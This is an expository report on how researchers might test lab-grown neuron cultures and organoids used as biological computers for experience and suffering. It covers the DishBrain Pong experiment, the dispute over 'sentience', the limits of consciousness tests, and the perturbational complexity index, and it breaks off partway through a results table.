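# Funding and research priorities for testing biological computers for experience

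## Biological computers and what would have to be measured

A biological computer, also called a neural computing system, is a machine in which living neurons process signals. The neurons grow on a chip whose electrodes stimulate them with small pulses and record their firing. Software links the stimulation and recordings to a task, such as moving a paddle in a video game. Many of the neurons are human. Laboratories have had rudimentary versions since the 2000s. Since 2025, customers have been able to buy one for about $35,000, and researchers can rent time on others over the internet.

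Human brains have experiences, and biological computers run on the same kind of cell. This raises the question of whether a biological computer could also have experiences, meaning that there is something it is like to be one. No existing test can confirm this or rule it out. Researchers also disagree about what a test should measure, which matters to funders because the competing answers call for different experiments.

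### How neurons become a computer

Technicians take skin or blood cells from a donor and reprogram them into induced pluripotent stem cells, which can develop into other cell types. Hindustan Times' *Spark notes* describes this as a sort of reverse ageing. Nutrients and chemical signals then turn the stem cells into neurons. With one standard method, human neurons take more than two months to start firing in synchronised bursts, while cells from the cortex of an embryonic mouse do so within two weeks.

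Growers can spread neurons over the chip in a flat layer or let the stem cells develop in three dimensions into a neural organoid, a clump of tissue that reproduces some features of a brain region. Researchers at the Institute of Molecular Biotechnology in Vienna published a method for growing such organoids in 2013. Organoids arrange themselves, following some of the early steps of fetal brain development, and form networks with their own electrical activity, which is why biologists use them to study microcephaly, autism and Alzheimer's disease. Researchers can also join organoids into an assembloid, in which neurons from the different organoids connect. One assembloid reproduces the pathway that carries pain signals towards the cortex.

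Both flat and round tissue sit on a microelectrode array, a chip with many small electrodes. Neurons cannot take in a picture or a number, so an engineer has to turn the input into pulses. The pulses can encode the input by the position of the active electrode (a place code) or by the number of pulses per second (a rate code). To produce an output, software counts spikes, the brief discharges by which neurons signal, in chosen patches of the chip and converts the counts into a command. Engineers write both conversion rules, so the same firing could be made to steer a cursor or set off an alarm.

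The remaining step is to connect output back to input. In a closed loop, the neurons' activity changes the stimulation they receive next, whereas in an open loop the pulses arrive regardless of what the neurons do. Most claims that neurons in a dish can learn depend on a closed loop.

### The DishBrain experiment

The best-known closed-loop system is DishBrain, in which flat cultures of neurons played a one-paddle version of the arcade game Pong. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes the work, which came largely from Cortical Labs, a Melbourne company where Brett Kagan is chief scientific officer.

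The team placed about 800,000 mouse cells, or about a million human ones, on each chip. Eight electrodes carried the input. The ball's position relative to the paddle determined which of them was active, and the pulse rate rose from 4 per second when the ball was at the far wall to 40 per second when it reached the paddle's side. Two other sets of patches on the chip served as "motor regions", one for moving the paddle up and one for moving it down. Every 10 milliseconds the software compared the firing in the two sets and moved the paddle in the direction of the more active one. Because no culture fires evenly, the software also rescaled each region's activity towards a common target. The software did not learn, so any improvement had to come from the neurons.

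Kagan's team used no reward in the usual sense, since delivering dopamine at the right moment is very hard in a dish. They relied instead on the free energy principle, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, the paper's senior author. It holds that any self-organising system that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings behaves so as to reduce surprise. Surprise here means −log *p*(*o*) for a sensory input *o*, which is large when the input is improbable under the system's internal model. A system cannot compute this quantity directly, but it can reduce "variational free energy", which is never smaller than the surprise, by improving its predictions or by acting to make the input more predictable.

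For Pong, the prediction is that if hits bring predictable input and misses bring unpredictable input, the culture should drift towards firing patterns that produce hits. To test this, all eight electrodes pulsed together after each hit, 100 times a second for a tenth of a second. After each miss, they fired at random places and times for four seconds, at twice the voltage, and the ball then restarted in a random direction.

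In 20-minute sessions, both mouse and human cultures had longer rallies in the last fifteen minutes than in the first five, and in that later period they outperformed every control group. The controls were chips with nutrient fluid but no cells, cultures that moved the paddle but received no input, and a simulated paddle moved by random noise. None of these improved, and neither did chips carrying kidney cells, which are electrically inactive.

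A follow-up varied the feedback across 486 sessions. In one condition, silence replaced the random pulses after a miss. In another, there was no feedback, so the ball bounced on after a miss and the electrodes kept signalling its position. Only the cultures with full feedback improved during a session. Cultures that got silence still played better than those with no feedback, which loosely fits the theory, since a restart in a random direction is itself unpredictable.

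The result is evidence of short-term adaptation, but it has several limits. The 239 sessions with playing cultures in the main experiment came from only 20 cultures. The team neither randomised the sessions nor blinded the people who ran them, though it blinded the analysis where it could. Human cultures began worse than the empty chips, so part of their improvement was recovery from a bad start. The learning also did not last, and the cultures seemed to start over each day.

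The explanation is less certain than the effect. Silence after a miss made the neurons' firing even more disordered than random pulses did, but the neurons learned less from it. Kagan and colleagues accept that a simple rule of "minimise disorder" does not explain the results, and they call their support for the theory inconclusive. They also mention a simpler explanation, in which the burst after a hit strengthens the connections that were just active and the random pulses break up the others. Ordinary changes at the synapses would then account for the improvement, without assuming that the culture is trying to do anything.

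### The dispute over "sentience"

Few people would have argued about this study if its title had mentioned only learning and not sentience. Kagan and colleagues wrote that their cultures showed "intelligent and sentient behavior", and they defined sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. They told the press that the cultures were sentient but not conscious, according to an AFP report published by Medical Xpress, *'Sentient' brain cells in dish learn to play video game* (2022). Tara Spires-Jones, a neuroscientist at Edinburgh who was not involved in the study, praised the work. But she told the Science Media Centre, which gathers expert comment for journalists, that these were "simple" circuit responses and unsurprising, because networks of neurons adapt this way in the brain.

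Thirty neuroscientists then objected in the journal that had published the paper. Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023), in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, disputed the central claim and defended what they called a widespread negative reaction among scientists. In their reply, *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) denied trying to create a stir. They wrote that they had meant "sentience" in a deflationary sense, as part of the vocabulary of work on the free energy principle, which gives everyday words narrow technical meanings. In that vocabulary, "surprise" is the quantity above, and a "belief" is a probability distribution. They proposed that papers carry glossaries and that the field agree on shared terms.

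The defence answers a charge of dishonesty, since the definition was there for anyone to read, but it is less successful at justifying the word itself. Read literally, the definition would also cover noise-cancelling headphones, which respond to sound through an internal process that adapts. The reply also cites another group as having found its formal definitions useful, but that group means something different by "sentience". In *Neural Stimulation of Brain Organoids with Dynamic Patterns*, Pereira, Garcia and Muotri (2023) define it as the capacity to perceive stimuli and to form a feeling that guides the response. They treat this as the biological groundwork for conscious experience, which may or may not follow. A feeling, even an unconscious one, is much more than adaptive responsiveness.

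Some writers apply the word "sentience" to plants, as *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research* notes, and others reserve it for beings that can have good and bad experiences. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, avoids the word because people use it for mere responsiveness, for consciousness in general, and for consciousness that feels good or bad. From here on, "sentience" means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, unless a source uses it differently. The DishBrain experiment did not test for sentience in this sense.

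### How much of the tissue the electrodes reach

A human brain contains about 86 billion neurons. An organoid typically has between tens of thousands and a few million cells, not all of which are neurons. A brain has about 86,000 times as many neurons as a culture of one million. AFP's report likened DishBrain to the brain of a bumblebee. The two have similar numbers of neurons, but the comparison overstates DishBrain's structural complexity. Kagan and colleagues point out that a single layer of cells allows far fewer connections than the three-dimensional brain of even a small animal.

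The instruments capture only part of this. The DishBrain chip had 26,400 electrodes, but the system could read only 1,024 of them at a time, about one for every thousand cells. About 400 of those lay in the regions that moved the paddle. The system stimulated the cells through the eight input electrodes, about one for every hundred thousand cells. It took 20,000 readings a second, which is excellent time resolution, but its spatial coverage was sparse.

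The company's commercial machine, the CL1, has more channels for input and fewer for recording. All 59 of its electrodes can carry input, according to HotHardware's *Cortical Labs Ships $35K Bio-Computer With Human Brain Cells For AI Research*, which puts the neurons at 800,000. Other outlets give different counts, including at least 200,000 in RTVI's *«Подлинный сдвиг»*, a Russian report citing *The Straits Times*. These two figures imply one electrode for every 3,400 to 13,600 neurons.

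These ratios somewhat overstate the gap, since one electrode can pick up several neighbouring cells. The problem is worse in an organoid, because a flat chip touches only the underside of the tissue. Recording from the whole volume has been a technical challenge, which *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?* describes as only recently becoming tractable. Any test of experience that relies on electrodes will therefore miss much of the activity. If the recording lacks a pattern that a theory of consciousness requires, the pattern may be absent from the tissue, or it may occur among cells the electrodes don't pick up.

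### What is for sale

Cortical Labs began shipping the CL1 in 2025, with a first batch of 115. Each unit keeps its neurons in a sealed chamber that controls gas, temperature and waste, and under good conditions they live for up to six months. Jacobs's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* gives the price as about $35,000, or $20,000 a unit for a rack of 30. Customers can also rent remote access, which in April 2026 cost about $2,170 a month, or about $1,600 a unit for ten units over six months, according to RoboHorizon's *Cortical Labs Is Now Renting Out Human Brain Cells in the Cloud* (2026). RoboHorizon is a minor outlet, but the Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Нейроны оформили в подписку*, cites a nearly identical $2,200 from *The Straits Times*. The rent has risen from the $300 a week reported in TechRadar's *What a deal! You can now rent human brain cells*.

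FinalSpark, a Swiss company, rents out organoids instead of flat cultures. University access starts at $1,000 a month, plus a $1,000 set-up fee. For that, one user can remotely stimulate and record from four organoids around the clock, sharing them with other customers. Selected projects get free access, and industrial clients must request a quote. The monthly fee was $500 at launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *Human brain organoid bioprocessors now available to rent for $500 per month*.

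In August 2026 the National University of Singapore's medical school, the data-centre operator DayOne and Cortical Labs presented the newest installation, a rack of 20 CL1 units in Singapore with neurons that the university grows itself. The units are promoted for their low electricity use. Stan (2026), in *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating*, gives Cortical Labs' figure of about 25 watts a unit and notes that the partners' announcement contained no energy figures. A low wattage means little without a figure for how much computing the units do. Ancha Baranova, a biologist at George Mason University, made the same criticism to Kommersant and added that most of the energy goes into keeping the cells alive.

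Cortical Labs says it has about 40 customers who own its biological computers or pay to use them remotely, and 4,000 people on a waiting list, according to Yeni Akit's Turkish news report *Bilim insanları peşine düştü... İnsanların yerini yapay zeka alacak! Beyin hücreleri*. The company's *Cortical Cloud* advertises breakthroughs "from customer service to security protocols", but the computers are mostly used for research, such as modelling neurological disease and watching how neurons react to drugs or alcohol, and for demonstrations with games like Doom.

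One line of this research matters for what follows. Sasitharan Balasubramaniam's laboratory at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln uses the CL1 for "reservoir computing". The neurons turn an incoming signal into a complicated pattern of firing, and only a layer of software at the output learns to interpret the pattern. With this method the group got a CL1 playing Mario Kart after a few minutes of training, where training the neurons themselves could take days. The machine as a whole learns the game, yet the neurons need not change at all. (In unpublished follow-up work the group reports that a culture retained Mario Kart after training on other tasks, so some cultures may change as well.)

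### Response, learning, experience and valence

When someone says that a dish of neurons "feels" its input, they may have any of four properties in mind.

Responding to a stimulus means only that the system's state changes when the input does. Every working culture does this. DishBrain's cultures did it even in the condition without feedback, where their play did not improve.

Learning is a lasting change in how a system responds, caused by what has happened to it. Kagan and colleagues showed it over minutes, and later groups have looked for it in organoids. As the Mario Kart case shows, researchers need controls to establish it, because the learning may be happening in the software rather than the cells. But they can measure it with electrodes and a good experimental design.

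Experience, which philosophers call phenomenal consciousness, means that there is something it is like to be the system. Seeing red and being dizzy are experiences. Experience and learning can each occur without the other. A spam filter learns, but hardly anyone thinks it experiences anything. A person with severe amnesia may retain nothing of the past hour and still have a headache.

Valence is the pleasant or unpleasant quality of an experience. Some experiences have little of it. Looking at a grey wall, for example, may be neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Even pain can lose most of its unpleasantness, since patients with a rare condition, pain asymbolia, report feeling pain but not minding it.

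Inferring valence from behaviour is risky, as DishBrain shows. Its cultures shifted away from firing that brought on random pulses. In a dog we would call that avoidance and suspect that the pulses were unpleasant, but in the dish, changes at the synapses may explain the shift completely. *Playing Brains*, an ethical analysis of the experiment, nevertheless argues that if the DishBrain team's theory is right, the design may risk producing artificial suffering. Someone who rejects the theory can reject that conclusion. Still, the argument gives some reason to doubt the team's position that the cultures were "sentient" in a sense with no moral weight, because the team's account of behaviour comes from a theory meant to cover feeling creatures as well.

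Experience and valence get most of the attention because they are linked to moral status. A being has moral status if others owe it consideration for its own sake, and not just because it belongs to someone or is useful. The usual argument is that if a system can suffer, some things people do to it are bad for it, which is a reason not to do them. If nothing can feel good or bad to it, it is hard to see what interests it has that people could harm. Jeremy Bentham made suffering the test for animals in the eighteenth century, and many ethicists still hold some version of his view.

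David Chalmers has argued that experience alone is enough for moral status. He imagines beings with rich conscious lives but no pleasure or pain, and he finds it monstrous to kill one for convenience. If he is right, a test for suffering would miss some systems that matter. Kant tied moral status to rational agency, which no cell culture comes close to having. Some more recent philosophers think that having goals of one's own might suffice even without experience. The goal in DishBrain would be a poor candidate, since the experimenters chose it, and Kagan and colleagues call the behaviour "externally defined".

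Finally, some people hold that human origin matters in itself, or that the potential to develop into a person is what matters. Human origin is relevant to machines that run on a donor's cells, but researchers can establish it from a record of where the cells came from, without measuring their activity. Potential depends on what the tissue could become, which is a question for developmental biology. A test for experience is useful to people who think that what the system undergoes matters, though even among them, Chalmers and followers of Bentham would want it to detect different things.

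## Why no existing test can confirm or rule out experience in a dish

Doctors already test people for consciousness, mainly patients who seem awake after a brain injury but do not respond. In one test, a researcher records the patient's brain activity while asking them to imagine playing tennis or walking through their home. If the activity looks like that of healthy people following the same instruction, the researcher concludes that the patient understood and is therefore conscious. *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (Bayne, Seth and colleagues, 2024) describes seven proposed tests. Nobody has put any of them forward as suitable for every kind of system, and according to the paper, no test exists for many of the groups where one matters most.

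A consciousness test is any procedure whose result should change how probable it is that a system is conscious, even if the result falls short of proof. To know how far a result should change that probability, researchers need to know how often the test gives the wrong answer. They have a way to estimate this for people, but not for cells in a dish.

### How a test earns trust in people

Tests for experience in people ultimately depend on what people say. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, call the ability to report one's experiences the laboratory's "gold standard" and note that confidence is lower for infants and brain-injured patients, who cannot talk about theirs.

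Researchers therefore begin with healthy adults. They record brain activity and ask volunteers whether they saw a flash, or wake sleepers and ask about dreams. They then look for a measure that is high when people report experiences and low when they report none, and choose a cut-off that separates the two groups with few errors. They do this before applying the measure to people who cannot report. The perturbational complexity index (PCI), a score for how complex the brain's response to a magnetic pulse is, works this way.

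The last step is a fairly small extrapolation, because an unresponsive patient has a human brain, had experiences before the injury, and may recover. Bayne and colleagues suggest checking the test against recovery. If patients who tested positive regain full consciousness more often than the others, that supports the test.

### Where the chain breaks

A culture cannot take part in the first step because it cannot report anything. Koplin and Savulescu (2020), in *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research*, add that an organoid lacks the behaviour that usually stands in for speech. An injured animal may give itself painkillers and a patient may blink or flinch, but an organoid can do none of these things. Most organoids have no sensory input or motor output, which is why Croxford and Bayne (2024), in *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness*, call questions about their consciousness exceptionally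 difficult to answer.

Biological computers have input and output, but engineers decide what output the neurons' firing produces. If they made the firing play the words "that hurts" through a loudspeaker, nobody should treat the sound as a report of pain.

To check a test without reports, researchers need independent knowledge of which cultures are conscious and which are not. They don't agree on any culture that is conscious. McKeown (2023), in *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey*, considers making a conscious organoid on purpose, to learn where consciousness begins and keep later experiments below that point. He rejects the plan, partly because he thinks useful models of brain disease will need complex assembloids anyway. Researchers would also already need a working test to tell whether the plan had succeeded.

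The obvious negative cases, such as dead neurons and the kidney cells used as a control for DishBrain, are too easy. They differ from a living neural network in so many ways that almost any electrical measure would distinguish them from it, whether or not the measure had anything to do with experience. A useful negative case would be active neural tissue, perhaps tissue that learns, that everyone agrees feels nothing.

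Scientists disagree about whether organoids could already be conscious. Most consider the chance that present organoids have any awareness "extremely low", according to *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research*. At a large neuroscience meeting in 2019, some American researchers claimed that organoids might already have some sort of consciousness, and called for a moratorium. *Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications*, a legal analysis, notes that even existing organoids could be conscious according to several theories. Also in 2019, about a dozen neuroscientists and philosophers met in San Diego to draw up an ethical framework. Scientific American's *Can Lab-Grown Brains Become Conscious?* reports that their paper was months late, partly because several of them could not agree on the basic requirements for consciousness.

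Applying human cut-offs to organoids is risky because their anatomy is different. Alysson Muotri's laboratory in San Diego grew organoids whose electrical waves resembled those of premature babies. Several researchers, including Steven Laureys, a neurologist who pioneered brain-imaging measures for unresponsive patients, told Scientific American that such resemblances could be coincidental and that organoid structures may be too small to measure accurately. Even a real resemblance would not settle whether an organoid is conscious, because some researchers doubt that a premature baby's brain activity is complex enough to count as conscious. *Brain organoids and organoid intelligence*, a review of the ethics, concludes that clinical measures would need comparative validation before they could be interpreted in organoids.

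The remaining option is to derive a test from a theory of consciousness. Bayne and colleagues count at least 22 theories that researchers take seriously, and the theories can disagree about the same creature. *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism* notes that fish cannot feel pain if consciousness requires loops between the thalamus and the cortex, since they have no cortex. They might feel pain if local feedback within a neural circuit is enough.

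Even a single theory can give two answers, because its supporters developed it for adults who can speak. According to global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), information becomes conscious when a brain-wide network broadcasts it to many processes. According to Scientific American, the theory rules out consciousness in organoids because they have no prefrontal cortex and receive no input. Wood, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids*, think the theory leaves room for it because organoids already show some signalling across distributed networks. Neither reading is clearly wrong, since the theory's supporters have not yet specified what would count as a workspace in a system unlike a human brain.

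To choose between theories of consciousness, researchers have to check what each implies about who is conscious, and for the disputed cases that takes a test they don't have. Anil Seth told Scientific American that confidence in a conscious organoid would largely depend on "what theory we believe in". *Methodological issues in consciousness research* makes the same point about AI, that a verdict is arbitrary if the theory behind it was chosen without an argument. Bayne and colleagues doubt that researchers could solve this by checking theories only against adults who can report their experiences and then applying the most successful one to dishes, because someone would still have to justify extending it from those adults to a dish.

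### Likeness to a brain, or computational architecture

Without a validated test, many ethicists judge whether an organoid might be conscious by how closely it resembles a human brain. Some estimates put the start of consciousness in a human fetus at around 25 weeks and the start of pain at around 30, but they are uncertain enough that 20 weeks is possible. Koplin and Savulescu infer from this that an organoid is not conscious until it resembles a fetal brain at 20 weeks, and that researchers should treat consciousness as a realistic possibility from then on. They admit that the method is coarse and would welcome functional measures.

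Boyd (2024), in *Moral considerability of brain organoids from the perspective of computational architecture*, criticises testing organoids for likeness to a brain. Organoids vary greatly depending on how technicians grow them, so tissue that matches a fetal brain in one feature may differ in the features that matter. Even in a human brain, it is hard to separate the structures responsible for consciousness from the activity around them. Systems that developed differently may also not have comparable mental capacities. A culture could therefore pass the test by reproducing a baby's brain waves but lack whatever produces experience in the baby, or fail it but have experiences through wiring that no brain uses.

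It is also easy to pick only the comparisons that support one's view. Wood and colleagues observe that sceptics list the differences between organoids and brains, advocates list the similarities, and both end up assuming what they set out to show.

Boyd proposes instead to look at how information moves through the tissue. He borrows a theory from Andrew Barron and colleagues, who divide nervous systems into five "computational architectures". In their view, each major change in the flow of information made new mental capacities possible.

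| Architecture | Found in | How information flows | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | Hydras, jellyfish | Through local interactions | Getting used to a stimulus, or more sensitive to it |
| Centralised | Nematode worms | Mostly forward, with one central controller | Learning that combines several senses or depends on context |
| Recurrent | Insects | Forward and back, so later stages influence earlier ones | Working memory, selective attention, predicting errors |
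| Laminated | Mammals, birds | Through many feedback loops running in parallel | Handling sequences, anticipating the results of actions |
| Reflective | Humans | Along routes that the system can change to suit the task | Possibly symbolic language |

Boyd places flat cultures near the decentralised end. Organoids show some directional flow, which might support responses like those of a centralised system, but he knew of no data showing recurrent flow in them. He hypothesises that nothing can feel good or bad to a system without recurrent circuits, because frustration, for example, involves comparing what happened with what the system expected. Researchers would first identify a culture's architecture, then predict what capacities it could have and test for them.

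Judging a culture by its architecture has an advantage over counting resemblances, because some of the predictions can be tested by experiment. If a culture has recurrent flow, researchers should be able to train it on a task that needs working memory, and it may fail to learn the task. Boyd uses this testability to answer the objection that architecture is just another name for resemblance.

Tests work better for memory and attention than for experience. If a culture passed a working-memory task, the result would show that it had working memory, but not whether it felt anything. Inferring feeling from that capacity would require a comparison with animals that have the same architecture, and whether insects have feelings is itself disputed. Boyd accepts that data have yet to confirm the links between architectures and capacities, and he leaves open how to assign an architecture to a particular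 organoid. With so few electrodes, researchers could also easily miss recurrent flow. In a closed-loop machine, some of the feedback runs through software, and it is unclear whether that software is part of the system under test.

### What a positive or negative result would be worth

The value of any test result depends on the test's sensitivity, which is the share of conscious systems that test positive, and its specificity, which is the share of non-conscious systems that test negative. Bayne and colleagues stress that both vary with the population tested. In human patients, following a command is a highly specific sign of consciousness, but its sensitivity is lower because a conscious patient may not hear or understand the command. The same sign may be far less specific in AI systems, some of which also follow commands.

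An illustrative example with invented numbers shows how much hangs on these rates. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 cultures of some type is conscious, and that a test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 95%. Out of 100,000 cultures, 100 are conscious and 99,900 are not. The test comes out positive for 95 of the conscious ones and, by mistake, for 4,995 of the others. A culture that tests positive therefore has a 95 in 5,090 chance of being conscious, or about 1.9%. The general rule is

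odds after a positive result = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

The multiplier here is 19, which is strong evidence, but the starting probability was so low that the culture is still very probably not conscious.

Nobody knows the test's specificity for a real dish. If it could be anywhere from 50% to 99%, with the other numbers unchanged, the probability of experience after a positive result could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 8.7%. A positive result could therefore roughly double the starting probability of 0.1% or raise it almost ninetyfold, and the experimenter could not tell which from the reading.

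How much a negative result lowers the probability of experience depends mostly on the test's sensitivity. A negative result from the 95% test would lower it from 0.1% to about 0.005%, which is reassuring. If the test instead catches only 20% of conscious cultures, 80 of the 100 conscious ones test negative, along with 94,905 of the others, and the probability falls only to about 0.08%. Buyers would therefore learn very little if a company included a negative result from this test with every machine it sold.

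The same insensitive test could still be good at confirming experience. If its specificity were 99.9%, it would be positive for 20 conscious cultures and about 100 others, so a positive result would raise the probability of consciousness from 0.1% to about 17%. The imagined tennis game that doctors use with patients is roughly this kind of test, because passing is strong evidence of consciousness but failing is weak evidence against it.

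Confirming experience in a dish and ruling it out are separate tasks, and each needs data that nobody has. Researchers cannot confirm experience without knowing how often cultures that lack it test positive, and they cannot rule it out without knowing how often cultures that have it test negative. A laboratory that claims to have grown a conscious organoid needs a specific test, meaning one that rarely gives false positives. A company that wants to show its machines feel nothing and a regulator who wants to prevent suffering both need a sensitive test, meaning one that rarely gives false negatives.

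A negative result can also come from an unsuitable test. Bayne and colleagues recommend first asking whether failure would be informative for the system being tested. It may not be if the electrodes reach only a small part of the tissue.

People also disagree about which mistake is worse. Bayne and colleagues expect that some of those who see high moral stakes will prioritize sensitivity over specificity, to avoid overlooking a system that can suffer. *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research* discusses Tomasz Żuradzki's counterargument that forbidding research on tissue without such moral status is also a mistake, and that anyone who ranks one mistake above the other needs to justify that ranking. The error rates can't provide that justification, but they would show how many mistakes of each kind a policy would produce.

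### Whether any instrument could do it

Some critics think better data would not help. Laureys told Scientific American that it is "just impossible to say meaningful things" about what such cells could think or perceive, because nobody understands consciousness. McKeown argues that until researchers know what consciousness requires, they are guessing whether an experiment causes suffering. He also holds that nobody can measure consciousness in something that does not behave.

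A serious philosophical argument supports this pessimism. Instruments register physical events, such as changes in voltage. From a complete record of those events, a scientist could in principle work out everything a culture does and how it does it, but could not tell whether any of this feels like something to the culture. People can compare readings from their own brains with their own experience, and they extend the comparison to others who are built like them and describe similar experiences. With a dish, they have to add a principle, such as "activity of this kind is conscious". They cannot test this principle by taking more readings, because interpreting those readings would require the same principle.

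Panpsychism, the view that experience is a basic feature of matter, makes the difficulty worse. McKeown does not endorse it, but he takes seriously the argument, made by the philosophers Galen Strawson and David Chalmers, that people are surer of the existence of experience than of anything else. He also thinks consciousness is common among fairly simple animals, so nobody should dismiss out of hand the idea that living neural tissue has it. If the most sweeping form of panpsychism is true, there are no non-conscious cultures on which to measure a test's specificity. Most panpsychists hold a more modest view, in which a rock has no experience of its own even if its particles do. They would still need a test to tell whether a culture is more like a rock or a mouse.

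Other philosophical views rule out conscious organoids from the start. In an interview with Undark (2025), Matthew Owen discussed two accounts of what is conscious. If consciousness is a pattern of brain activity, an organoid that reproduced the pattern would be conscious. If the conscious thing is the person who has the brain, an organoid can never be conscious, because it is only a part. Someone who holds the second view starts from a probability of zero, which no test result can raise. But the view is weaker when applied to an organoid in a dish because, as McKeown notes, an organoid on its own is not part of a larger being.

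If no instrument can detect experience in a dish, none can show its absence either, so none of this supports the confident claim that dishes feel nothing. Wood and colleagues accuse the firmest sceptics of this overconfidence. To avoid the problem, *Human Brain Organoids and Consciousness* (Niikawa, Hayashi and colleagues, 2022) proposes that researchers assume organoids are conscious where treating them as non-conscious might harm them, and then ask what kinds of experience they could have. This rule is reasonable for a laboratory that already has grounds for concern, but it gives less help in deciding where to start applying it, because almost any living tissue could qualify unless someone first judges how likely experience is.

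Because of the gap between activity and experience, no reading can prove that a dish is conscious. The same is true of other people, yet an anaesthetist who checks whether a patient is awake does better than guessing. A result counts as evidence of consciousness if it is more likely when the system is conscious than when it is not. Bayne and colleagues speak of "shifting the dial", and they accept even procedures with fairly low specificity as consciousness tests, provided the results carry some information. Evidence can also add up. In the example above, a culture that passed two 95% tests would have about a 27% chance of being conscious if the tests' errors were independent. That condition is hard to meet, because tests calibrated on the same awake adults may share the error that matters most, in which a peculiarity of human brains is mistaken for a mark of consciousness.

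For every test that exists today, the multiplier for a dish is itself a guess. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by learning how tests perform in cases between a talking adult and a dish, as Bayne and colleagues propose. Even without an exact figure, learning that the specificity was above 90% would, in the example, raise the lowest possible value after a positive result from about 0.2% to about 0.9%.

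## The case for measuring how a network responds to a pulse

Some researchers think a test for experience in a dish of neurons should measure how the neurons affect one another, whatever the dish is being used for. They would give the tissue a brief pulse and score how complicated the response is. Neurologists developed this method for unresponsive patients. It draws on a theory of consciousness in which neither behaviour nor speech matters, so it is an obvious candidate for testing a system that has neither.

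### The theory behind the pulse

Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first published in 2004, starts from experience and reasons back to what could produce it. Its supporters believe every experience has certain features, two of which matter most for testing. An experience is differentiated, because someone who sees a blue book on a desk could have had an enormous number of other experiences instead. It is also integrated, because nobody sees the book's colour apart from its shape, or the left half of the scene apart from the right.

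IIT's supporters then argue that a physical system can have these features only if its present state constrains what its own previous and next states could be, and the whole does this to an extent that its parts, taken separately, do not. They call the amount of this extra constraint Φ (phi). Roughly, a theorist finds it by cutting the system in two on paper, replacing the signals that cross the cut with noise, and working out how much less the present state then constrains the past and future states. The theorist repeats this for every possible cut, and Φ is the smallest loss. If some cut causes no loss, Φ is zero and there are really two systems.

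Φ depends more on wiring than on size. About four fifths of the neurons in a human brain are in the cerebellum, yet people who lose their cerebellum remain conscious. IIT's supporters say this is because the cerebellum consists of many small circuits that hardly interact, so cutting the connections between them would have little effect. A network whose signals only travel forwards has no integrated information, because its later stages never affect its earlier ones.

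Under integrated information theory (IIT), an organoid with no input and no task could be conscious, much as a dreamer is, but running the right program would not make a system conscious. Tononi and Christof Koch hold that a perfect simulation of a brain on an ordinary computer would feel nothing, because the computer's circuits lack the brain's pattern of causes. Living neurons connected in loops do have some integrated information (Φ). *Brain Organoid Computing* (2025), a survey of the field, concludes that organoids therefore count as at least somewhat conscious under IIT, but adds that some researchers consider the theory flawed as a guide to cultures. In principle, IIT also determines which parts of a closed-loop machine belong to the conscious system. They are the set of elements whose Φ is higher than that of any overlapping set, which would probably exclude the software.

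Nobody can compute Φ for a real culture. Treating each of the 59 electrodes on a small chip as a single on-off element would still leave about 288 quadrillion ways to cut the system in two, and the calculation would also require knowing how each of the 2^59 possible states leads to the next. Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013) point out in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* that earlier indices of this kind worked only for simple simulated systems or under very restrictive assumptions. The group, which included Tononi, introduced the perturbational complexity index (PCI) as a measure hospitals could use.

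### How researchers calculate the index

The calculation has five steps.

1. A magnetic coil held against the head sends a pulse into one patch of cortex, about 150 times over, while 60 electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity (EEG). The researchers average the first 300 milliseconds of the responses, so that activity unrelated to the pulse cancels out.
2. The skull blurs the signal, so software estimates which of about 3,000 points on the cortex it came from.
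3. A statistical test compares each point at each instant with its activity before the pulse. The software writes a 1 where the response is significant and a 0 where it isn't. This gives a table with a row for every point and a column for every instant.
4. An algorithm called Lempel-Ziv compression counts how many different patterns it needs to write out the table.
5. The researchers divide that count by the count they would expect from a random table of the same size with the same share of 1s.

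As a formula,

PCI = *c* × log₂(*L*) / (*L* × *H*), where *H* = −*p* log₂(*p*) − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Here *c* is the number of patterns, *L* is the number of entries in the table and *p* is the share of them that are 1s. *H*, the source entropy, equals 1 when half the entries are 1s and approaches 0 when nearly all the entries are the same. Without *H*, the score would partly reflect how much activity the pulse set off.

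Two short strings show how the compression works. The algorithm reads from left to right and cuts the string into blocks, each of which is the shortest stretch that it cannot copy from what came before. In 0101010101010101, the first 0 is new and so is the first 1. Everything afterwards repeats the previous two digits, so it forms one block:

0 · 1 · 01010101010101

The string 0100111010001011 also has eight 0s and eight 1s, but in a less regular order:

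0 · 1 · 00 · 11 · 101 · 000 · 1011

The third block is 00 because 0 had already appeared and 00 had not. The last is 1011 because 101 had appeared and 1011 had not.

The first string takes three blocks and the second takes seven. Since half the digits are 1s, *H* is 1, and log₂(16) is 4. The formula gives 3 × 4/16 = 0.75 for the repetitive string and 7 × 4/16 = 1.75 for the varied one. Short strings can score above 1 because the formula assumes a very long string, for which a random sequence would score about 1. If the repetitive pattern continued for 1,600 digits, it would still take three blocks and its score would fall to 0.02.

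A brain can score low in two ways. The response may stay close to the pulse, which suggests that the areas of the cortex have stopped influencing one another. Or it may spread widely but look the same everywhere, so the table is large but compresses well. Casali and colleagues show both in one volunteer, who scored 0.51 when awake. In deep sleep, the same pulse caused a brief local response and a score of 0.21. A much stronger pulse then set off a slow wave across the whole cortex, but the score rose only to 0.23.

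### How well it works in people

Casali and colleagues calculated the index from recordings of 52 people. In healthy people who were awake, neither the place nor the strength of the pulse made a significant difference to the index.

| State | Range of PCI |
|---|---|
| Awake, healthy | 0.44–0.67 |
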